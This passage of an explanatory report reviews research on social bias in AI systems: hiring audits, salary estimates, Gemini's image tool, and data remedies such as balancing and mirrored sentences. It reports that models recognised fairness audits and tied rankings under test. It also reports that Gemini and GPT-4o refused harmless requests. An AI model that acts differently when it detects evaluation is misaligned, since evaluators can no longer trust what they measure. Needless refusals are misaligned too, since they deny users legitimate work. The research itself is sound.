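In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word-list test on newer models, using 15 of the stereotypes. They ran each model with and without reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers.

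| Models | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, all the models still showed clear bias. Reasoning removed more than two-thirds of it for the OpenAI and Anthropic models and made no significant difference for the other two. The OpenAI row compares two separate models, so reasoning may not explain the whole reduction. The Claude Opus 4.1 comparison is cleaner because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model.

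They also tried words with no connection to social groups. "Cause", for instance, is neutral but usually appears near bad things, such as damage and illness. Reasoning did not reduce these associations, so its effect seems specific to stereotypes, perhaps because it gives a model the chance to recognise one and apply what it learned in post-training. All of these models are at least a year old, and the results may not hold for their successors.

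### The Gemini pictures

Post-training and other late corrections can also go too far. In February 2024 Google let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people, using the image generator Imagen 2. It turned the feature off about three weeks later, after Gemini produced pictures of historical figures of the wrong race. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) described these pictures as misleading. According to the technology site MobileSyrup, Gemini had produced racially diverse groups when asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and had shown some of America's Founding Fathers as non-white.

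Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known faults of image generators. Because Gemini had users all over the world, he reasoned, someone who asked for football players or a person walking a dog would probably want to see a range of people. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said that a user who asks for a Black teacher or a white veterinarian should get one.

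Raghavan did not say how Google had done the tuning. It could have trained the model further or had software add words to users' requests. Adding "of various ethnicities" to every request for people would correct a generator that drew nearly every dog-walker as white, a pattern it could have learned from unrepresentative training pictures. But it would also override what the generator had learned from accurate photographs of German soldiers in 1943. To avoid this, Google would have needed a correction that accounted for the time and place in the request, and tests that included historical prompts as well as everyday ones.

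## How language models judge and write résumés

A recruiter can screen applicants with a language model by putting a job posting and an application into a prompt and asking for a yes or no, a score or a ranking. Amazon's program was trained on ten years of résumés, but a language model usually isn't trained on the employer's past hires, so prejudice in the employer's records can't affect its answer. Any bias has to come from pretraining, post-training or the recruiter's wording of the request.

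Paired-résumé audits are also much easier to run on software than on employers. Researchers can send an employer only a few invented applications for a vacancy without raising suspicion, but they can show a model the same résumé under hundreds of names.

### From GPT-3.5 to later models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited 14 models with 6,006 real American postings for entry-level jobs. They wrote four pairs of profiles for each posting, 24,024 in all. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a name that Americans associate with Black people and the other a name they associate with white people. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview. For 13 of the models, they also compared men's and women's names in 48,048 pairs. The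 table shows the gap in callback rates for six models.

| Model | Race gap, in percentage points | Gender gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | No clear gap |
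| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured white names or men. It called back only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all pairs. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment in which human recruiters at 108 Fortune 500 companies favoured white names by 1.6 points. Every later model either favoured Black names or showed no clear gap, and the same was true of women's names. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, at 3.01 points. The smallest gaps in the table may be due to chance, because one or two of the 27 tests should look significant even if no model were biased.

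These gaps are small by the four-fifths rule, the usual measure in US employment law. Even the 5.80-point gap would pass if the model called back at least 29% of the women. The models still fail the standard of equal treatment, because only the name differed.

An average gap can also understate how often a name matters. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. Its gap of 3.01 points implies that about 2,180 of those pairs favored the Black name and 1,460 the white one. The name apparently decided outcomes in both directions, and most of these cancelled out in the average.

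The change over time is less certain than the individual gaps, because only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports results from a 2024 thesis that tested seven models of roughly that age, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. Overall, those models hired women about 14% more often than otherwise identical men, so a preference for men was not typical of the period. There is more support for an early preference for white applicants. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024), models wrote more than two million emails telling applicants whether they had got the job, and tended to favour white applicants.

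Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training explain the shift. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) gives this some support. In its tests, base models' hiring decisions depended little on demographic traits, while post-trained models favoured women and Black candidates more strongly and marked down disabled candidates. But models may start to favour women before post-training. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), seven of ten base models gave women a small but statistically significant advantage, and none gave them a significant disadvantage. Five of the ten also marked down applicants over 40, the group behind one of the claims against Workday. An audit that varies only race and sex would miss the penalties for age and disability.

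In an often-cited older study, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had software rank résumés for a range of jobs. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which re-analyses the study's data, describes the models as large language models, but Keita and colleagues specify that they were embedding models. An embedding model turns a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers, and the software ranks résumés by how close the two lists are. It writes no answer, so it is more like a scorer that measures resemblance, as in Case C, than like a chatbot.

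*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models used to retrieve résumés could be as sensitive to edits unrelated to race or sex as to demographic edits. A difference in how a model treats résumés with two different names is therefore better evidence of bias if the same pattern appears across many names.

### Five newer models with no clear bias

An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and emergency medicine, sending 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

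They used 12 invented profiles in each field and presented every profile under 40 names that signal race and sex. The models rated applications from one to five, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups. About two of them should have looked significant by chance alone, and after a correction for this, none was. These are the hiring results for Black names compared with white ones:

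| Type of answer | Estimated gap | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Rating from one to five | +0.047 rating points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Ranking of four applicants | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 |

A positive number favours Black names. The ranking estimate includes extra data that the researchers collected after their main analysis.

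The first row rules out an average gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's for these five models and these profiles, but any one of the models could still have a gap. Gao and colleagues also tested one of the five, Qwen3.5-397B, and found a gap of 1.04 points in favour of Black names. If the other four had no gap, that would move the average by only 0.2 points, which is within the plausible range.

The yes-or-no result also depends on how many profiles were borderline. The models shortlisted 56% of the hiring applications. They could have reached about that figure by accepting seven of the 12 profiles under almost every name and rejecting the other five, in which case changing the name would hardly ever have changed the decision. The ratings are more sensitive to small differences, and they show a slight advantage for Black names, but it is not statistically significant after the correction.

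To check that their method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the medical rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. The hiring sample was larger, and its results rule out a ranking penalty as large as 0.067 positions, the largest in the charity study. The lending and medical tests could have missed a penalty of that size.

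The results also do not cover cues other than names, such as dialect, which has brought out stronger stereotypes in other tests. The prompts were short and plain, and most of the models answered without writing out any reasoning. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups, but the internal signals that influenced a model's hiring decisions differed by group. This difference harms nobody by itself, though it could affect decisions under another prompt.

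### What the test itself changes

Models can often recognize an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran gave them four copies of the same application under names from different racial groups, then asked in a separate session what the request was for. Without any hints, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked all four applicants equal every time.

The models also tied every group of four applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so those ties don't show that the models were being cautious about race. The prompt allowed ties, and a tie is the obvious answer for applications with the same qualifications. These comparisons therefore show almost nothing about how a model would treat people with different qualifications.

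For the ranking results, the researchers instead mixed applications of different quality, with each racial group appearing equally often at every quality level. Only 2% of the models' unprompted answers described these requests as fairness tests. When a multiple-choice question listed that option, the models chose it 70% of the time, but they chose it 74% of the time for similar groups of applications with no racial differences, because listing the option had suggested the answer.

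An applicant's place in the list mattered about as much as any demographic trait. Being listed first was worth 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the rankings. The estimates are too uncertain to show that order mattered more. An employer can remove this advantage by shuffling the list and asking again. Otherwise, an alphabetical list would favour people whose surnames start with A, and surnames vary between ethnic groups.

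Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a bias that did not exist. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants' ratings seemed to fall by 0.32 points relative to those of white applicants. But the sample had paired Black names with weaker applications. Once they compared the same applications under both sets of names, the difference was 0.01 points.

### Company details and instructions to be fair

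Simple prompts can also make a model look fairer than it would be in practice. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés from IT workers, with the names changed, and told them in several ways not to discriminate. With these simple prompts, interview rates for Black and white names were within about two percentage points of each other.

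The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from two points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of six to nine points. The largest gap in any test was 12 points. Whenever the added details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

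The gaps stayed about the same after Karvonen and Marks removed phrases that could have encouraged them, such as "people from all backgrounds", which came from Meta's careers page. The instructions against discrimination could also have contributed. The averages all come from prompts that included such an instruction, so they can't show the effect of the company details alone.

The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

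Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and none of the model's explanations mentioned race or sex. An engineer can look up the penalty on "women's" in a simple word-based scorer, but a recruiter who reads a language model's reasons could find nothing wrong with any single decision. To see the pattern, the recruiter would have to compare decisions on many pairs of résumés that differ only in the name.

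Removing names did not solve the problem either, because a college can suggest a candidate's race. The researchers added membership of an alumni network to anonymous résumés. Some named Howard or Morehouse, historically Black institutions, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Several models favoured the résumés that named Howard or Morehouse. Amazon's program, by contrast, marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

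Colleges also differ in prestige and location, so the gap might not have been about race. To check, Karvonen and Marks located the internal signal that distinguished Black from white people in unrelated examples, then set it to a neutral value while the model read the résumés. This greatly reduced the gap, which is good evidence that race was involved. The same method left gaps below 2.5 points in all their tests. Employers that use a model through a company's online service can't do this, because they have no access to the model's internal values.

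*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in Japanese. The models scored 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format from one to ten, under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Women's names raised the overall score by an average of 0.16 points. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender made no significant difference.

Hiding the name removed nearly all of the effect, but this was almost inevitable because the two versions differed only in the name. Real résumés contain many other clues to a person's sex. The test résumés came from American applicants, and Claude had converted them, so they may not resemble those of Japanese workers. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder.

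Two of the models produced different results in the Japanese test and in the audit by Gao and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured women only in the Japanese scores, while Llama 3.3 70B significantly favoured women only in the American yes-or-no decisions. The language, the jobs and the type of answer all differed, so the comparison can't show which one mattered. An employer would learn little about its own use of either model from a single published figure.

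### Better ratings, lower salaries

The direction of bias can depend on what the recruiter asks. Gerszberg and colleagues asked models how qualified a candidate was, whether to hire the person and what salary to offer. The models generally rated women higher and recommended hiring them more often, but most of them suggested lower salaries for women. With all industries combined, the pay gap was under three cents in the dollar. The widest gap was 11 cents, for consulting jobs with the Mistral model, even though that prompt included an instruction to evaluate candidates fairly and without bias.

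Keita and colleagues found a similar pay gap with a much larger set of résumés. They took 2,484 public résumés without names and made 12 versions of each, for men and women from six ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive words. A woman's version might call her "understanding" and a "people manager", while a man's might call him "technical" and a "technical lead".

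Five models evaluated each version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

Those figures combine the effect of the applicant's apparent sex with the effect of the descriptive words. Keita and colleagues therefore swapped each separately in 300 of the résumés, using four of the models. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter.

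| Model | Man's name, title and pronouns | Words typical of men |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No clear effect | 1.03% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% |

When the models acted as the senior expert, a man's name clearly raised the estimate only for Llama, but the words still clearly raised it for all four models. The words acted as proxies for gender, like the verbs "executed" and "captured" in the Amazon story. But part of their effect could be reasonable, because a technical lead may earn more than a people manager.

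It is not known why the same model might prefer to hire a woman and then offer her less. Its salary estimates may draw on pay figures in the training data, where women earn less on average, while questions about whom to hire more closely resemble the cases that post-training covers. Neither study tested this explanation. Most of the models they tested were small or several years old, so current models may not show the pay gap. The audits that include newer models asked for ratings, rankings or interview decisions, so they would not have detected it.

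### Résumés that ChatGPT wrote

Job seekers also use language models to write résumés. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to invent résumés for people in 54 occupations. They used 16 women's names and 16 men's names, chosen to be equally familiar and to suggest similar ages, and collected 34,560 résumés in June 2024.

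The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. When the researchers gave no name or gender, the résumés fell between the two. American census data show no clear difference in age between working men and women, so the age gap in the résumés does not simply reflect the workforce.

Guilbeault and colleagues found the same pattern online. In about 1.4 million images and videos, women looked younger than men on every platform. The researchers also measured how strongly GPT-2 Large, a language model OpenAI trained on web text, associated 3,495 words for kinds of people with gender and age. The more strongly the model linked a word with men, the more strongly it linked that word with old age, with a correlation of 0.87.

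Some of the sources are accurate about the people they show. In photographs on the film database IMDb, the women's recorded ages were 6.5 years lower than the men's on average. But film stars are a poor sample of the workforce, so a model that learned about women's ages partly from such photographs would portray women as too young in most other jobs, even if every record in its corpus were accurate.

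The training data could plausibly have caused this pattern, but the evidence is a correlation. OpenAI has not published the training data for GPT-4o mini, and its post-training could also have affected the ages. Nobody has changed the ages in a corpus and retrained a model, as Biderman and colleagues did with pronouns.

Guilbeault and colleagues then had ChatGPT score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each additional year of age added about 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men.

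ChatGPT had written a different résumé each time, so this was not a paired audit, and older men may have scored well partly because ChatGPT had given them better careers. The first half of the experiment is stronger evidence, since the researchers chose the names and everything else followed from them, but it applies mainly to invented people. A woman who asks a chatbot to improve her résumé normally supplies her own dates and jobs, which leaves the model less to make up. The wording can still vary with her name, as Leininger and colleagues found with German résumés.

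Recruiters also use models to summarise applications. In the same work where they tested retrieval models, Seshadri and colleagues found that changing cues to an applicant's race led to meaningful differences between summaries more often than changing cues to gender. If a summary leaves out a relevant job, the applicant could miss out on an interview, even if the recruiter who reads it treats every applicant alike.

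### Training a model on skewed decisions

None of these audits used a model that had learned from an employer's records. Recreating Amazon's conditions would require fine-tuning a language model on one company's real hiring decisions and then auditing it, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) comes from a company with real hiring data, but the company had used it to train its own matching model, which it compared with ready-made language models.

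The closest experiment with generative models used invented judgements. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had models recommend to a person either an occupation held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. They collected preferences between possible answers, then altered a growing share of them to favour the stereotyped choice. They trained a reward model on these preferences, used it to pick answers, and fine-tuned three language models on those answers.

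The more preferences the researchers altered, the more often the fine-tuned models matched people with stereotyped jobs. The bias also spread to film recommendations, although the fine-tuning data covered only jobs. An employer that fine-tuned a chatbot on skewed hiring decisions might likewise change how it handles other tasks, such as writing appraisals. A reward model that scored answers against a list of named behaviours passed on little of the bias.

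The experiment shows that skewed labels can bias a generative model much as they bias a résumé scorer. But the researchers chose the kind and amount of bias, and real hiring records may be skewed less consistently. Recommending an occupation also differs from choosing among applicants.

In a related experiment with a simpler model, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, used 1,112 real applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They raised men's scores by an average of b points and lowered women's by the same amount. They then used an OpenAI embedding model to turn the applications into numbers and trained a scorer to predict the altered scores.

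To measure the resulting bias, they made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. The scorer's average advantage for the male version was approximately

gap = −0.64 + 2b × 0.91

Changing the cues raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91. If the numbers had contained no information about sex, this increase would have been zero and the altered scores would have added no gap. With b at 1, the male version gains about 1.2 points. With b at 2.5, it gains about 3.9, and almost no women remain among the top 20% of applicants. Removing the obvious cues did not fully hide the applicants' sex, as was also true of the real résumés that Parasurama and Sedoc studied.

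The formula's other term, −0.64, is the gap when b is zero. In that case the scorer favoured women, even though the admissions officers' scores showed no significant difference between men and women with similar qualifications. Isley and colleagues attribute this to the scorer using signs of an applicant's sex as a stand-in for some qualifications that the numbers left out. Those qualifications mattered to the officers and were more common among women.

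They suggest that the same thing could have happened at Amazon, in the other direction, and the Reuters report doesn't rule it out. Suppose the company had hired people fairly on the results of a coding test, and 10% of the men and 5% of the women had passed. If the program saw the résumés and the hiring decisions but not the test results, the records it saw would be the same as those in Case B, and it would learn to penalize the word "women's" in the same way.

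## What changing the data can and cannot repair

An engineer who suspects a model has learned bias from its data can change the data and train the model again. The usual choices are to collect more examples from underrepresented groups, give some examples more weight, add copies with the gendered words swapped, remove harmful text, or correct the recorded outcomes. These remedies address different faults. In Case B, the employer hired 10% of the men but only 5% of the equally capable women, so the fault is in the recorded outcomes, and most of the remedies do not fix it.

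| Change to the records in Case B | Weight on "women's" | Estimated chance of being hired, with "women's" on the résumé |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.66 | 5% |
| Four times as many women apply | −0.49 | 5% |
| Women's records repeated until they equal the men's in number | −0.43 | 5% |
| Copies added with "men's" in place of "women's" | −0.65 | 5% |
| Offensive text removed | −0.66 | 5% |
| Records reweighted by sex and outcome together | 0 | 9% |
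| Wrongly rejected women relabelled as hired | 0 | 10% |

The last column combines the word's weight with the average applicant's chance of being hired. It stays at 5% in the first five rows because in each of them the employer hired 5% of the women who used the word. The weight shrinks when there are more women in the records because it compares the word's users with the average applicant, whose chance of being hired falls as more women with the same poor chances are added.

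The mirrored copies also fail, because men's résumés contain no gendered words to swap. The only effect is that the scorer learns to penalise "men's" as well, a word no applicant uses. Swapping would have worked better if every résumé had stated the applicant's sex, because each would have counted once as a man's and once as a woman's.

### Collecting more, and balancing what is there

Adding records helps when the data include too few people from a group. It improved the smile detector that had been trained on too few women, and it would shrink the penalties that rare words receive by chance in Case A. But collecting more records is often slow. An employer that received 1,500 applications from women in ten years would need another 30 years to have four times as many. A recruiting drive could shorten the wait, but it might bring in women unlike the earlier applicants.

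Balancing uses the data that already exist. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pictures of people, 600 of men and 400 of women, and 90 of the men and ten of the women are engineers. Dropping 200 of the men at random leaves 400 pictures of each, but about 60 of the remaining men are engineers, still six times as many as the women. To break the link with engineering as well, a developer could keep all ten female engineers and only ten of the male ones, but this would cut the number of pictures of engineers from 100 to 20.

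Let s be 1 for a picture of a woman and 0 for a picture of a man, let π be the target share of women, and let q be the chance of keeping a picture. The average of q(s − π) has to be close to zero over the whole corpus, which brings the overall share of women close to the target, and also over the pictures of each occupation, which removes the association between gender and occupation.

In *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues used an algorithm built on these two conditions to balance a large set of captioned web pictures. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, which match pictures with text, most of them on a billion examples each. Balancing removed about 10% of the data.

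They measured two biases. The first was a tendency to label a picture "man" rather than "woman" when nothing in it settled the question. Training on more of the original data did little to reduce this tendency, but balanced data reduced it even when used only in the last 10% of training. The second was a tendency to link occupations with men or women. Its strength depended on how much of the training used balanced data, and whether those data came first or last made little difference. A short round of fine-tuning on balanced pictures can therefore correct the first bias and leave most of the second.

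The Pythia experiment did weaken a model's links between jobs and gender, but it did so by replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of training, a much more drastic change than balancing the two.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried removing the link between gender and possible proxies, such as computers and briefcases. The first habit weakened further, but the links between gender and occupations were stronger than with simple balancing, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

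In a larger test, they trained a newer kind of matching model, SigLIP, on ten billion examples from a higher-quality set, with and without balancing that included the proxies. They showed each version one picture of a man and one of a woman and had it choose which person was, for example, a nurse. The table gives the widest gap for any occupation between the chances of choosing the man and the woman.

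| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one sex about 69% of the time. After the data was balanced, it still did so 65% of the time, so most of the bias remained. The comparison appears to use one model of each kind, so some of the difference could be chance.

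Balancing affected the quality of the models differently. In the earlier models, it improved the classification of objects but made matching pictures with captions less accurate, because it had removed pictures of people. SigLIP got slightly better at both. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of pictures for which it found a correct caption in its top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. Balancing also did not significantly change how well the earlier models could tell men from women, so their lower bias did not come from losing that ability.

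### Mirrored sentences and harmful ones

When the problem is what a corpus contains about a group, a developer can use counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each gendered sentence with the gender reversed. In the invented corpus of 10,000 sentences, "nurse" appeared with "she" in 60 sentences and with "he" in 20. Adding the reversed copies brings both counts to 80. "Engineer" goes from 20 sentences with "she" and 50 with "he" to 70 with each. The method is crude because it also turns a sentence about a woman giving birth into one about a man giving birth.

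Testing such changes properly requires training a model from the start, which takes a lot of computing time. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) reduced that time in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* by using a corpus of 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13. Training took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, the older language model theirs resembles. Words for men made up 2.07% of the corpus and words for women 1.03%. The researchers measured bias by averaging the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores.

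Mirroring enlarged the corpus by about 59%. The model trained on it learned some grammar more slowly at first but nearly caught up, and its bias stayed clearly below that of the model trained on the original text. To check whether repetition caused the lower bias, Trhlik and colleagues trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated. Its performance fell as much, but its bias fell only a little. Four runs of the mirroring experiment with different random starting points gave similar results.

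A related method used another language model to rewrite the corpus, randomly changing references to gender and race within sentences. This reduced bias more than mirroring did and slightly improved performance. It also covered more traits and introduced more varied wording.

The researchers then removed the 3.39% of sentences that software had flagged as toxic or hateful, which reduced bias significantly and harmed performance slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much, so the fall in bias depended on which sentences were removed, not just how many. When Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the flagged sentences instead, performance did not drop, but bias fell surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have introduced Llama's own biases.

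Filtering can also remove much of what a group's members wrote, and these scores do not measure that loss. Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist for the web corpus C4 removed 42% of the documents in African American English, a slightly higher share than Deas and colleagues later found. It removed only 6.2% of those in the English associated with white Americans.

These models fill in missing words and do not write stories or judge résumés, and the tests measured only their preferences between prepared sentences. Trhlik and colleagues propose using small models to find promising methods with little computing power, but developers would still have to check those methods on large models. Results from Yahia and colleagues also suggest caution about filtering in general. Leaving the instruction collection FLAN out of the Dolma corpus lowered a model's overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised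 its score for stereotypes about physical appearance.

### Repairs after training

Changing a finished model's training data means paying to train it again, so most research on reducing bias in language models has tried to alter the trained model instead. Some researchers look for a direction in the model's internal numbers that carries gender and remove it. Others train the model a little further on balanced text.

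Trhlik and colleagues applied six of these methods to BERT and two small models. Removing gender directions lowered overall bias, but removing race directions did not, and it harmed accuracy. Further training on mirrored Wikipedia text reduced bias but also lowered performance somewhat. Penalizing stereotyped answers about pronouns reduced bias the most, but it also harmed performance the most.

The experiment tested whether small models respond to these repairs as BERT does, and one of them matched it closely. It did not rank early repairs against late ones. Trhlik and colleagues argue for changing the corpus because late repairs often hide bias from simple tests without removing it, and Yahia and colleagues also favour intervening in pretraining. But a late repair aimed at one known decision can work well, as when Karvonen and Marks neutralised the internal signals for race and gender in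 models judging résumés. An employer that did not build the model can only make repairs after training.

### Correcting the outcomes

None of the experiments with pictures and sentences involved biased outcomes like those in Case B. In that case, the direct remedy is to relabel the 75 women whom a fair employer would have hired, but they are hard to identify. A common method trains a model on the existing records, ranks the rejected women by their scores, and relabels those at the top. Because that model has learned from the biased decisions, it tends to pick the women who most resemble past hires.

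New raters could instead judge the applications with names and other signs of sex hidden. Rating all 10,000 at ten minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours, and the raters wouldn't know anything the employer had learned in interviews.

Reweighting by sex and outcome together is easier. It counts each hired woman 1.85 times and each hired man 0.925 times, with small adjustments for rejected applicants, so that both sexes have a hiring rate of 9.25%. The penalty on "women's" disappears, but every label stays the same. If all 75 capable women the employer turned down had taken a career break, and none of the women it hired had, the scorer would still learn that women with a career break do not get the job, however much extra weight the hired women received.

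For Peña and colleagues' synthetic applicants, perfectly correcting the biased scores would have raised women's share of the shortlist from 30.6% to 51.4%. Real employers have no unbiased scores to restore, and they may not know whether their records need correcting, since a fair coding test could have produced the same records as Case B. Even accurate labels can leave a gap, as they did in Isley and colleagues' admissions scorer.

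### Data that models write

Developers can also use a model to write the examples that a corpus lacks, as *Beyond Privacy* (2023) recommends. A developer trains a generative model on unfair records, constrains it to follow a fairness rule, and publishes the synthetic records it produces. Other people can then use those records to train fair models without being experts in bias. For Case B, the rule might be that the chance of being hired must not depend on sex.

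*Beyond Privacy* describes this as a way for a publisher to guarantee that later models meet the chosen requirement. The guarantee depends on choosing the right requirement. Equal hiring rates among invented applicants would not reveal which real women the employer had wrongly rejected.

Without such a constraint, model-written data can make a skew worse. Suppose women are 40% of the engineers in stories that people wrote. A model learns this share perfectly, but its developer samples from it at a temperature of 0.7, which favours the likelier choice. The next model trains on those stories and produces its own at the same setting, and so on. Each generation raises the odds of a woman to the power of 1/0.7:

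| Generation | Women's share when each model trains only on the previous model's stories | Women's share when half the training stories are always human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written stories | 40% | 40% |
| First model | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 30% | 33% |
| Third | 23% | 31% |
| Fourth | 16% | 30% |
| Fifth | 8% | 29% |

If people write half the stories, the share levels off at about 28%. With plain sampling, the share could drift by chance but would not steadily decline. At a temperature of 0.7, an exactly even split would hold, but if the share slipped to 48% by chance, it would fall to 6% after ten more generations of model-written stories.

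Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) found in *Fairness Feedback Loops* that models trained on earlier models' output can lose accuracy, fairness and representation of minority groups over successive generations, even when the first dataset is unbiased. Choosing representative examples for each round of training reduced these losses.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) sets up a similar chain with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model writes biographies by continuing the openings of real ones from *Bias in Bios*, then trains on biographies written this way. The model's design and training settings stay the same, which helps isolate the effect of the text. The researchers used a temperature of 0.9, at which women's share in the example above would fall only to 33% after five generations.

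Commercial developers usually select and filter a previous model's text before training a new model on it, which could counter a skew or add to it. The skew need not favour men. OLMo 3's post-training, for which other models wrote many of the answers, moved its stories towards women.

### Is bias only a problem of data?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) that a model's design also contributes to harm. One of her examples is compression, which makes a model smaller so that it needs less computing power to run. Compression may barely change overall accuracy while increasing errors on rare kinds of example. If it lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% for 50 people and leaves it unchanged for another 950, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. Changing the design may also be easier than collecting complete data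 about everyone.

Girrbach and colleagues used a picture corpus alone to predict 60% to 70% of the variation in gender bias between words. But they compared words within the same model, so a design that exaggerated every imbalance would not have weakened the prediction. Their result is strong evidence that data determine which words a model associates with men or women, but much weaker evidence about how strong those associations are.

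Other experiments that keep the data fixed support Hooker's argument. In *CLIP the Bias*, models linked occupations with gender more strongly when they trained for longer on the original data. The random starting point also affects bias, as it did in the ten Pythia models that Yahia and colleagues compared.

The two positions are compatible. Design can enlarge or reduce a pattern in the data, and it determines how much accuracy rare groups lose, but it cannot by itself recover information that the records never contained. In Case B, a designer could require the scorer to treat men and women alike, but the records would still not show which rejected women were capable.

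### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk, and Article 10 sets legal standards for the quality of the data used to train high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as high-risk.

The duty does not apply to hiring systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards for meeting the requirements were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and only one standard, on quality management, had been published by then.

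Systems on the market before 2 December 2027 have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using an older résumé scorer that never met the standard.

*Article 10*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires much more than counting men and women. The table applies its main requirements to the program that Reuters described.

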